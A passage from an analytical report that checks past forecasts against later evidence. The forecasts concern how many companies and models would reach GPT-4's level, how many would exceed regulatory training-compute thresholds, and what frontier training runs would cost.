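Without these four models, 16 remain. The next table adds the four language models from 2023 and divides the 16 at the date of Marcus's post. It leaves out the video models Sora and Veo 2, as Habryka did.

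| Announced | Language models above 10^25 FLOP | Running total | Developers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 4 | 3 |
| 1 January to 10 March 2024 | GLM-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus, Metabrain, Inflection-2.5 | 10 | 7 |
| 11 March to 31 December 2024 | GPT-4o, Nemotron-4 340B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1-405B, Mistral Large 2, Grok-2, GLM-4-Plus, o1, Doubao-pro, o3 | 20 | 11 |

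In Habryka's version of the prediction, Marcus wrote that "we will see" this many models, which could mean new models or all those in existence by the end of the year. There were 16 new models and 20 in total, both well above Marcus's range. Habryka's own count of 20 matches the total, but partly by accident, since he was listing models from 2024.

The table also shows that ten such models already existed on the day Marcus predicted 7–10. Nobody knew that at the time, because the count depends on estimates that Epoch AI made later. Marcus's memory of "about two" matches a different measure, Epoch AI's benchmark index, on which only OpenAI and Anthropic had reached GPT-4's level by then.

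The number of models falls within his range only if six of the 16 new models are excluded. Two of the six are o1 and o3, which OpenAI probably built on another model's training run. The other four are GLM-4, Mistral Large, Metabrain and Inflection-2.5, whose estimates are within about 20% of the threshold. Excluding all six leaves exactly ten, but adding models that matched GPT-4 with less compute, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, would take the count above ten again. A count based on Chatbot Arena would be much further outside his range, because 70 models ranked above the original GPT-4 there by the end of the year.

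The forecast looks a good deal better if it was about companies.

| Companies counted at the end of 2024 | Number | Compared with 7–10 |
|---|---|---|
| At GPT-4's level on Epoch AI's index | 9 | Within range |
| Named by lhl, plus OpenAI | 10 | Within range |
| With a language model above 10^25 FLOP | 11 | One too many |
| Past GPT-4 on the index or Chatbot Arena, fine-tuners removed | 17 | Far too many |

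The nine companies that lhl named besides OpenAI were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, 01.AI, Mistral, xAI and Amazon. This list is one person's judgement, and Amazon's best model was slightly below GPT-4 on the index.

Marcus probably had companies in mind. His last prediction was that the profits would be split "7-10 ways", and only companies can share profits, so he seems to have imagined seven to ten firms with one main model each. But he wrote "models", and he did not use this defence when he replied to Habryka. The prediction as written was too low by about half. It was quite good as a forecast about companies, though still low on the most inclusive count. It was also better than Emad Mostaque's "about five", if Mostaque was forecasting the same thing.

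### Prediction markets on open-weight models

Forecasting sites asked more narrowly whether anyone would release a GPT-4-class model for download by a given date. In Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), just over a hundred people estimated the chance that a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 2025. The question ran from 28 September 2023 to 31 December 2024 and resolved yes. Meta had released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024.

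The forecast stood at 99% when the question closed, but this is no evidence of foresight, since the model was already out. The relevant probability is the one from autumn 2023, when nobody outside OpenAI had matched GPT-4, even with a closed model. The same problem affects Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, which had a deadline of 2027 and also ended at 99%.

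An early forecast is available for a harder question, *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), which was asked about several years. The answer for January 2024 was no. At some point after that, Metaculus showed a 15% chance for January 2025, 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028. The answer for 2025 was yes.

One common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. Here it is

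(0.15 − 1)² ≈ 0.72

A perfect Brier score is zero, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. One bad result doesn't show that the forecasters were generally too pessimistic about open-weight models, and this one depends on a loose definition of the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, released in the last week of 2024, scored almost ten points below o1 on Epoch AI's index. If "frontier" had meant within five points of the leader, as in the stricter count of who kept up, DeepSeek-V3 would not have qualified, and the 15% forecast might have looked sensible. Metaculus later annulled the question for 2026.

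The cleanest test covered closed models as well as open ones, and its answer depended on one unmistakable event and one source. NMorrison (2023), in *When will an LLM replace GPT-4 at the top*, asked when GPT-4 would lose first place on the leaderboard now known as Chatbot Arena. The final community forecast was 19 April 2024, 24 days after GPT-4 lost the lead on 26 March. By the end, forecasters had an easier task because they knew that Claude 3 Opus was out.

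Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, had several markets on whether an open model would match GPT-4, but their wording caused trouble. *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* required a model to beat GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023 rather than the original, on "at least X" major benchmarks. The creator promised to specify X later but then went quiet. The model's "codebase" also had to be public, and traders could not agree on what a language model's codebase is or whether Llama 3.1-405B would qualify. The market ended as N/A, meaning it produced no answer.

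A precise number avoided some of these arguments but was easier to game. Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* used GPT-4's published score of 86.4% as its threshold. One trader pointed out that a model with only 13 billion parameters had already matched GPT-4 through data contamination, meaning that material from the test had leaked into its training data. The creator defined "open source" unusually broadly, counting any model whose weights people outside the organization could get, even if hackers had stolen them, because he was interested in misuse and proliferation.

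Manifold's question *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* used AlpacaEval, a test in which one language model judges the answers of others. An open model had to come within one percentage point of GPT-4's win rate. One trader asked, "Which GPT-4?", and another thought Nvidia's Nemotron had already settled the question if it meant the original.

Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* had more workable criteria, requiring equal or better results on at least three standard, general benchmarks. Traders put 88% on the second half of 2024, which was correct according to Epoch AI's index. But that figure comes from January 2025, so it too is mostly hindsight.

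Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the boldest claim that any of these markets covered when he said in October 2023 that open-source models would "soon become unbeatable". In September 2024, traders on Manifold's *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* gave a 12% chance that, by the end of 2025, open-source models would be clearly more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed models, or have most of the business spending. They were right to doubt that open models would be more powerful, because the best open-weight models were still months behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025. Cost-efficiency is more debatable, since open models were often very cheap to run.

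### Cheap models and concentrated revenue

Prices are the best evidence that GPT-4-level performance had become common. The blogger lhl compared the cost of a million tokens, assuming three tokens of input for every token of output. GPT-4 cost $37.50 at launch. By December 2024, customers could get roughly the same quality from GPT-4o for $4.40, Amazon's Nova Pro for $1.40, or Llama 3.3 70B for as little as $0.20, less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

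The most capable models had barely become cheaper. OpenAI's o1-preview cost $26.25 on the same basis, only 30% less than GPT-4 at launch. This is partly why lhl gave the prediction of price wars half a mark, although Chinese companies and firms hosting open models had cut their prices severely. Habryka gave it a full mark but noted that frontier developers could charge a large premium.

"Very little moat" is harder to judge because it has no number. Habryka mostly accepted it but objected that the leading companies had hardly changed over the years, which one would not expect if nothing protected them. According to lhl, the moat was capital, distribution, product development and large amounts of compute. Marcus later made a narrower claim in his review of 2025, that nobody had much of a "technical moat". Rivals have kept matching each new level of capability within months, so the narrower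 claim has held up well. The broader one has not, because the need for money and chips also keeps competitors out.

Marcus predicted with medium confidence that in 2025 American and Chinese models would converge further and some European systems would reach roughly the same level. He was about right on the American and Chinese models. European systems did not catch up, at least on Epoch AI's index, where none of the eight developers at GPT-5's level in June 2026 was European.

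Marcus's prediction about profits was half right. He observed at the start of 2025 that most companies building models had lost money and that larger firms had more or less bought at least three of them, with little profit for their investors. In April 2025 he again described profits as modest at best in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* (Marcus, 2025). Habryka's low mark rests partly on Nvidia's enormous earnings, which seems unfair because Marcus explicitly excluded hardware makers from the prediction.

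But the profits were not "split 7-10 ways" either, because most of the companies made none and revenue went mainly to a few. Habryka named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the only model developers that mattered financially. Revenue was still concentrated in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic earned far more from AI than China's leading firms.

Marcus and Sernau both reasoned that similar models would force prices down and leave little profit for anyone, which fairly describes the market for GPT-4-level models by the end of 2024. But neither expected so many customers to keep paying for a better model, even when it was only six or seven months ahead of the free ones. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, three years after Sernau asked who would pay for a restricted model if a good free one existed.

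## Forecasts of how many would cross the compute thresholds

A government that regulates AI models by training compute needs to estimate how many companies and models its rule will cover, at least so that it can hire enough people to read the reports. Few people published such forecasts in 2023 or 2024, and the official figures from those years described the situation at the time. Two detailed forecasting models appeared in spring 2025. Their projections for 10^25 FLOP look about right so far. Their projections for 10^26 FLOP were 7 to 10 AI models by the end of 2025, but the public evidence supports only two, or three if a speculative estimate is included.

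### The early estimates

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from companies above the thresholds in the 2023 executive order. Its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), estimated that "between zero and 15" companies were above them at the time of publication, so the figure of 15 was not a forecast. The bureau expected the number to grow over the next few years, though it thought that updates to the thresholds might limit the growth.

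US agencies have to check whether a new rule would burden small businesses. The range is so wide because the bureau only had to show that its rule would affect a few "well-resourced technology companies", and either two or fourteen companies would have met that requirement.

A company would have to report if it had passed the order's threshold for models or clusters, or planned to within six months. Epoch AI gives Nvidia's H100 a peak of 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of these chips to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or half as many at 8-bit precision. The bureau noted that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so most of the companies it had in mind probably qualified through their clusters.

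There is no official count to check the figure against, because the bureau never completed the rule and a new administration revoked the order behind it. Even a completed rule might not have produced a public count, since the bureau treats the answers to a mandatory survey it sent developers in January 2024 as confidential. Judging by outside evidence, 15 was a safe upper limit for models. Nobody was publicly known to have passed 10^26 FLOP as of September 2024, and by late 2026 only about eight American developers seemed to have the hardware to do so. Cloud companies with large clusters but no models of their own could have added a few more.

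In July 2024, Epoch AI asked its staff how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026. A note in its 2025 report gives their average 90th percentile, which was 25 models, but no median. The typical staff member therefore saw about a one-in-ten chance of more than 25. The known count at the start of 2026 was far below 25, which is consistent with the forecast but hardly tests it, since someone who expected 3 models and someone who expected 15 could both have given 25 as their 90th percentile.

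In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues forecast that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP during 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. The forecast missed by less than two months, as Grok-3 passed the threshold when it came out in February 2025. The largest known training run grew 22-fold in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Grok-3, or about fivefold a year. This was faster than the forecast assumed, but nearly all of the growth after 2023 came in one jump. A smooth fourfold-a-year trend from GPT-4 would have crossed 10^26 in spring 2024. The trend closely matched the size of the largest run over two years but was unreliable for predicting its release month.

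Rahman and colleagues also wrote that by 2026, models trained with 10^24 FLOP would be over 1,000 times smaller than the top models. For that to be true, a top model would have to be trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times as large as a run of 10^24.

Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model with at least* (2023) covered only Chinese developers. It opened on 30 May 2023 with a threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, and attracted only 13 forecasters. The question could have run until the end of 2025 but resolved on 28 May 2024. By then the leading Chinese developer was well past the threshold, because Zhipu AI had released GLM-4 in January, less than eight months after the question opened. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts that model's training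 compute at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the threshold. A closing date is not a forecast, but this one suggests that the question's writer thought a wait of two and a half years was possible.

### What European officials expected

The European Commission appears never to have published the number of providers above its 10^25 threshold, although it receives notifications from them. In late 2024 it wrote of "a handful of companies", but Epoch AI's later evidence indicates that eleven developers had already passed the threshold by then. The Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* refers to a "small number of providers". *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers had signed the code, but doesn't give a total.

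*An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an outside guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a more specific estimate, putting the group at 5 to 15 companies worldwide. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 12 developers, or 9 without the models closest to the threshold, so the range was right, if generous. The number with duties in Europe could be smaller, because the duties don't apply to companies that don't offer their models there.

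The Commission can change the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. He also wrote that "tens of models" would pass the threshold in the coming months. He may have meant the total, which had reached 33 almost a year earlier, or new models, which would require a faster pace than Epoch AI had ever recorded.

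### Kumar and Manning's model

Kumar and Manning published the first detailed projection, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, on 24 April 2025. They forecast the number of models above each threshold to the end of 2028. To do this, they started from total AI compute, took the share used for training, and divided it among models of different sizes.

For the growth of total compute they had two estimates. Epoch AI's database of notable models showed the compute used for training growing 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. A forecast by Dean, based on chip production and data-centre construction, gave 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning trusted Dean's figure more and gave it three times the weight:

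(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

They call this weighting subjective and add random variation around it. They then assume that 40% of the compute goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Estimates of this split vary widely. In another Epoch AI model, which they cite, training takes 90% of compute in 2024.

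The division among models follows a pattern that they found in every year from 2017 to 2023. If M is the size of the year's largest model, the share of training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is close to

(m / M)^k

where k is between 0.9 and 1.1. With k = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, and models in the next tenfold band down get 9%.

In 2023, for example, developers used an estimated 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP on all the models in the database combined. The largest was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

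| Size of model (FLOP) | Share of 2023 training compute | Compute for the whole band (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 | 90% | 1.22 × 10^26 |
| 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 | 8.6% | 1.16 × 10^25 |
| 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 | 1% | 1.36 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^22 | 0.1% | 1.43 × 10^23 |
| 5 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^21 | 0.01% | 1.51 × 10^22 |

(The paper prints the three smallest shares a hundred times too low. The percentages here follow from its FLOP figures.)

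For a future year, the program picks random model sizes within each band until it has used up the band's compute. The top band's compute in 2023 was enough to train two models as large as Gemini Ultra, with some left over, or 24 of the smallest models in the band. The count therefore depends heavily on how evenly developers spread their compute.

A short calculation shows how heavily. Let L be the largest model's share of the year's training compute, so that the total is M / L. With k = 1, the compute spreads evenly over sizes from zero to M. Dividing each slice of compute by the size of the models in it, and adding up the slices above a threshold T, gives the expected number of new models above T:

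N ≈ (1 / L) × ln(M / T)

Kumar and Manning draw L at random, mostly between 0.05 and 0.5, with a middle value of about 0.16. For models within a factor of ten of the largest, M / T is 10, and the formula gives about 14 models at that middle value. Their own median is 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028. An L of 0.4 gives about six models and an L of 0.065 gives 35, which are the ends of the range they report across those years. So most of the width of that range comes from uncertainty about L.

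The historical data on L are sparse and erratic. GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the database's training compute in 2020, Minerva for 15% in 2022, and GPT-4o for about 10% in 2024. Kumar and Manning favoured low values for later years because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale. Lower values of L produce higher forecasts of the number of models.

The logarithm in the formula also explains why the forecast number of models grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. If the compute of the largest model grows 4.1-fold a year, each year should bring about nine more new models above a fixed threshold than the year before. The median forecast for 10^25 FLOP rises by 22 models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028, reaching 165 at the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306). The median for 10^26 FLOP at that date is 81 (45 to 148).

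Kumar and Manning warn that these totals are not counts of regulated models. The EU might not count a video model as general-purpose, and its rules may not cover a model that went on sale before August 2025. But companies that modify someone else's model could add to the total.

The paper's 10^26 threshold comes from the AI Diffusion Framework, a Commerce Department rule of January 2025 on exports of AI chips and of the weights of some closed models. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the framework, two days before some of its requirements would have taken effect. The paper had come out 19 days before the announcement. Its forecast for 10^26 stayed relevant because New York and California later used the same number in their laws.

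### Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI published its own projection at the end of May 2025. It starts with the largest training run and bases the rest of the projection on it. The size of that run is the number of chips, times the speed each chip achieves in practice, times the length of the run.

Epoch AI's starting values for 2025 imply a training run fairly close in size to Grok-3's. A $3 billion cluster, at about $35,000 per H100 including servers and networking, has about 86,000 chips. Running at half their 16-bit peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. In the median scenario, the size of the largest run then grows 4.6-fold a year, mostly because developers spend more on hardware and less because of better chips and longer runs.

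To estimate the other training runs, Epoch AI takes the distribution of model sizes since 2010, relative to the largest model at the time, and adjusts it so that a chosen number of models are "near" the largest, meaning more than a tenth of its size. It then draws as many models from this distribution as it expects developers to publish that year. The three scenarios differ in how much developers spend, how many models they publish and how many of those are near the largest.

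| Scenario | Largest cluster, 2030 | Notable models a year, 2030 | Of which near the largest | Above 10^26 by start of 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI had first tried $300 billion for the median and $2 trillion for the aggressive scenario, but cut both after working out how much electricity all the implied training runs would need.

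In March 2025, thirteen Epoch AI employees forecast two of the scenarios' inputs, and Epoch AI chose trajectories that roughly pass through their averages. It also set one input of the aggressive scenario to agree with the July 2024 staff figure of 25 models. The scenarios and the staff forecasts are therefore not independent evidence.

The two models produced similar forecasts for 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median was 7 at the end of 2025 and 24 a year later, while Epoch AI's was 10 and then about 30. This agreement is less reassuring because both used Epoch AI's database of notable models and because they disagreed about an important input. Kumar and Manning expected about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, while Epoch AI's median scenario only reaches 11 in 2030. Kumar and Manning counted 7, 19, 16 and 11 such models in the years 2020 to 2023, which could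 support either view. Epoch AI found that this input mattered a great deal to its projections for the first few years and much less by 2030.

### How well the models fitted the past

Kumar and Manning report that their forecasting model gives 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, with an interval of 18 to 27. Epoch AI had found 24, and its later list has 22 from that period, also well inside the interval. But Kumar and Manning set the size of 2024's largest training run to GPT-4o's estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure nobody forecasting from 2023 data would have had.

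Using GPT-4o as the largest model of 2024 raised the forecast. If total training compute in 2024 was 4.1 times that of 2023, the formula then gives 19 new models. Adding the 4 from 2023 makes 23, which matches the paper's result. With the same compute growth but L at its middle value of 0.16, as in later years, the largest run is more than twice as big as GPT-4o and the formula gives about 14 new models, for a total of 18. The observed 24 would then have been near the top of the plausible range, making the forecast less impressive but still respectable.

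They also ran the model for 2020 to 2023 and found that its 90% intervals contained all 24 historical counts they checked. They call this "considerable evidence" that the intervals for future years will hold, but that claim is too strong. The ranges for k and L came from the same years, so the check didn't test the model on new data. Four of the 24 counts were zeros in years when nobody had trained a model near the threshold. Some of the remaining intervals were very wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, when the true count was 54.

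Epoch AI's test was fairer because it used only data up to a cutoff year to predict later years. Its predictions of new models in 2024 were off by 5 on average across the four highest thresholds with a 2022 cutoff, and by 8.5 with a 2019 cutoff. Epoch AI considers this a good result. That is true for thresholds with dozens of models above them, but at 10^26 FLOP, where the forecast was 10 models, an error of 5 would be half the total. The test also extended the past trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from spending on hardware, as the full model does, so it doesn't show whether the three spending scenarios are realistic.

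### The score in late 2026

The table compares each forecast with the public evidence. For 10^26 FLOP, the "known" counts include only Grok-3 and Grok 4, the models with reasonably firm estimates.

| Forecast | Predicted | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, May 2023: Chinese lab above 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | Question open to end of 2025 | GLM-4, January 2024 | Happened early; no forecast to score |
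| Rahman and colleagues, April 2024: first model above 10^26 | During 2024 | February 2025 | Narrow miss |
| Rahman and colleagues, April 2024: largest run by 2026 | Above 10^27 FLOP | About 5 × 10^26 known | Miss, unless a run is undisclosed |
| Epoch AI staff, July 2024: models above 10^26 by 2026 | 90th percentile of 25 | 2 known | Consistent, but a weak test |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, September 2024: US companies above its thresholds | 0–15 at that date | No official count | Cannot be settled; probably right |
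| artificialintelligenceact.eu: companies above 10^25 | 5–15 | 12 in mid-2025 | Right |
| Kumar and Manning: models above 10^25, end of 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 22–24 | Right, with the largest model given |
| Kumar and Manning: above 10^25, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 33 by May 2025 | Very likely right |
| Kumar and Manning: above 10^25, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | No recent count | Not yet due |
| Kumar and Manning: above 10^26, end of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 2 known | Too high on known models; otherwise open |
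| Epoch AI: above 10^26, start of 2026 | 10 | 2 known | Too high on known models; otherwise open |
| Kumar and Manning: above 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | At least 2 | Not yet due |
| Epoch AI: above 10^26, start of 2027 | About 30 (scenarios 10–80) | At least 2 | Not yet due |
| Kumar and Manning: above 10^27, end of 2026 | 2 (0–5) | None known | Not yet due |

The forecast of 45 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025 is probably the best in the table. The count had passed the bottom of the interval in May. Developers needed to announce 12 more models in the remaining seven months, or 1.7 a month, to reach 45. They had announced 1.5 a month in 2024 and 2.2 a month in the first five months of 2025. They would have needed more than four a month to exceed the top of the interval.

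The median forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026 requires about 2.3 new models a month from June 2025 onwards, slightly more than the fastest pace so far. The interval's lower limit of 51 requires only about one a month. A total between 60 and 75 seems most likely, below the median but well inside the interval.

Early data also fit Kumar and Manning's forecast of models near the frontier. They expected 14 new models in 2025 within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute, with an interval of 7 to 25. With Grok-3 as the largest, a model needs 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP to qualify. By the end of May, Epoch AI had estimates above that for five models from 2025: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. It had no figures for Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1, any of which might qualify. A regulator that wanted to cover a manageable and steady number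 of models could set a threshold relative to the largest model, if developers disclosed enough to apply it.

The results for 10^26 FLOP are harder to interpret, partly because the estimates keep changing. Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025 that two public models had passed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list also has two, but one of them is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May. The estimate for at least one of the two models counted in April must since have fallen below 10^26 FLOP or been removed.

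Past releases give some support to a total in the twenties by the end of 2026. Developers announced 22 models above 10^25 FLOP in the 21 months after GPT-4 came out. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, 22 months after Grok-3 came out, is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP. They were in effect forecasting that developers would announce models above the second threshold about as fast as they had above the first.

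That would be a lot of models for the five developers with by far the most compute. A total of 24 is nearly five each, and Epoch AI's 30 is six each, counting every pretrained base model once. OpenAI got eight models onto the 10^25 list in just over two years, but no other developer had more than six. The lower limit of 12, or two to three each, is much more plausible.

### Slower growth in pretraining

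Both models assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing more than fourfold a year. As far as outsiders can tell, they did not grow that fast, and GPT-5 even used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer, each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, so at that rate GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP.

A shortage of chips was one cause. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require a company's computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considered unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, since capacity would need to grow about fivefold a year. The chips also need to be in one place, because splitting a run between data centres is less efficient. In 2025 only xAI's Colossus seemed large enough for a run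 of 10^27 FLOP.

Developers had also found that training an already pretrained model to reason through problems gave gains comparable to those from a larger pretraining run, for a small fraction of the cost. The larger runs of 2025 didn't give them much reason to favor size, either. In You's view, OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Grok 4, which xAI had pretrained on more data than any other model, was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

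OpenAI's supply of compute grew about as fast as Kumar and Manning assumed, and the world's supply grew somewhat more slowly than they assumed. Their assumption that a constant 40% would go into training models for release was weaker. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Research includes many experiments, so the share that went into training released models must have been less than half, and it probably shrank.

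Epoch AI did forecast a low count in its conservative scenario, but it assumed the cause would be investors refusing to pay for larger clusters after disappointing progress. Instead, spending on data centres boomed, and developers used much of the new capacity for other things.

Slower growth can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts and the known models. Kumar and Manning's medians imply a largest run of about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. If the largest run stayed at 5 × 10^26 and L kept its middle value of 0.16, the formula would give 10 new models above 10^26 that year instead of 17. Their median for the end of 2026 would fall from 24 to 17, still far above two. If developers spread their compute over several runs of that size, L would be lower and the count would fall less, or rise.

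### Undisclosed models and the limits of the database

Most of the remaining gap is probably because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their training compute. Even if a forecast of 7 or 10 models at the end of 2025 was correct, people outside the companies might not be able to confirm it.

Strictly read, however, Epoch AI's forecast was of the number of models that would appear in its own database of notable models, and it extended a trend in models whose training compute Epoch AI could estimate. If two or three such models passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, the forecast of 10 was wrong, whatever companies had trained in private. Epoch AI had considered the problem of missing compute estimates, but judged that it would make little difference, because the number of notable models with known compute had been growing faster than the number of all notable models. It also assumed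 that the largest models would usually be public and well documented. That assumption was reasonable in early 2025, but developers now reveal the least about their largest models.

The database also covers smaller models less completely, which affects the lower threshold more. It includes only notable models, for instance those that set a record on a benchmark, cost over $1 million to train or had over a million monthly users. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, and only 156 of them were notable. Kumar and Manning therefore treat their medians as closer to a lower bound. Models just above 10^25 FLOP were at the frontier in 2023, and nearly all were notable. By 2026 the largest known run used 50 times as much compute, and some models just above the threshold will probably never be added. A count from the same database at the end of 2026 could therefore be below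 77 even if the true number is 77 or more.

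## Why cost and efficiency were misjudged

Most forecasts of who could match GPT-4 depended on a view of what it would cost, and many confused the rising cost of the largest training runs with the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, which was falling quickly. At rental rates, the chips for GPT-4's training run cost about $90 million in 2022. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek had trained a better model for under $6 million on the same basis. Forecasters who expected cost to keep most developers out had good evidence about the largest runs, but a developer that only wanted to match GPT-4 could spend much less.

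### What the largest run cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 models that were each among the ten most compute-intensive at release. The cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9).

Their preferred measure of a training run's cost is the value its hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assume chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones come out. On this measure, GPT-4 cost $40 million, the most of any model up to the end of 2023. Other measures give very different costs for GPT-4.

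| What the figure for GPT-4 includes | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final run: loss of hardware value and electricity | $40 million |
| Final run: rental of the chips | About $90 million |
| Whole development, with experiments: loss of hardware value | $90 million |
| Whole development, with electricity and research staff | Roughly $140–190 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

The first, third and fifth figures come from Cottier and colleagues. The rental figure comes from the calculation in the next part of this section, and the staff total is based on their finding that hardware made up 47 to 64% of development costs for four well-known models. The highest figure is twenty times the lowest, so two people could both be right about "the cost of GPT-4" and draw opposite conclusions about who could afford it. A company that has to build its own cluster must pay the purchase price, while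 one that can rent chips for three months needs much less money.

To project the trend, Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023. By the start of 2027, 3.8 years later, the costliest publicly announced run would cost

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

They rounded this to a billion dollars and concluded that only the best-funded organizations could finance frontier models. Their interval for the growth rate gives a figure between about $560 million and $2.3 billion.

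The trend held up well until mid-2025. xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have taken some 350 million hours on H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. That would cost $700 million at a rental price of $2 an hour and just over $1 billion at $3. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as those from their own measure, so by their measure Grok 4 would have cost $350 million to $530 million. This is somewhat above the roughly $300 million their trend predicted for July 2025.

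Measured by rental price, the billion-dollar training run may have happened a year and a half earlier than forecast. By the forecast's own measure of cost, a billion-dollar run would need at least 10^27 FLOP on H100s, and more on newer chips, which do more computation per dollar. Nobody is known to have trained a model at that scale.

In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year, Cottier and colleagues report. The largest 2024 models with a compute estimate, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B, would have cost only $50 million to $80 million to train at 2023–24 rental rates. Amodei later said that Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's", as quoted by Epoch AI. His April forecast may have referred to hardware purchases, or to runs that began in 2024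 and produced models later.

In September 2024, traders on Manifold's *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?* put the chance of none at 60%, of one or two at 23% and of three to five at 14%. By mid-December, with two weeks left in the year, the chance of none was still only 73%. The traders had some reason to be less sure than the public evidence would suggest. The market's rules included hardware, electricity, staff and data as long as the spending was new and for that model, which leaves open how much of a newly bought cluster to include. If the whole cluster counts, GPT-4 nearly qualified in 2022. One trader also pointed out that GPT-4 had finished pretraining months before the public knew it existed, and the same could be true of any run completed late in 2024. The obvious candidate is Grok-3, which came out in February 2025 and, at the same rental rates, cost $650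 million to $970 million before staff and data.

"None" is probably the right answer if we count only final training runs and price their compute at rental rates. A similar Manifold market, *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute*, has a deadline at the end of 2026 and was still open in May 2026. Nobody had traded on it, so its 55% probability was only a starting value.

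Forecasters on Metaculus expected steep growth too. By October 2024, the question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* had resolved at $178 million for the first year it covered, and the median forecasts for the next two dates were $379 million and $873 million. The first figure is more than four times Cottier and colleagues' maximum, so the question must have used a broader measure of cost.

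### The price of repeating GPT-4's run

The rental cost of a training run depends on four numbers:

cost = compute needed ÷ (chip speed × utilization) × price per chip-hour

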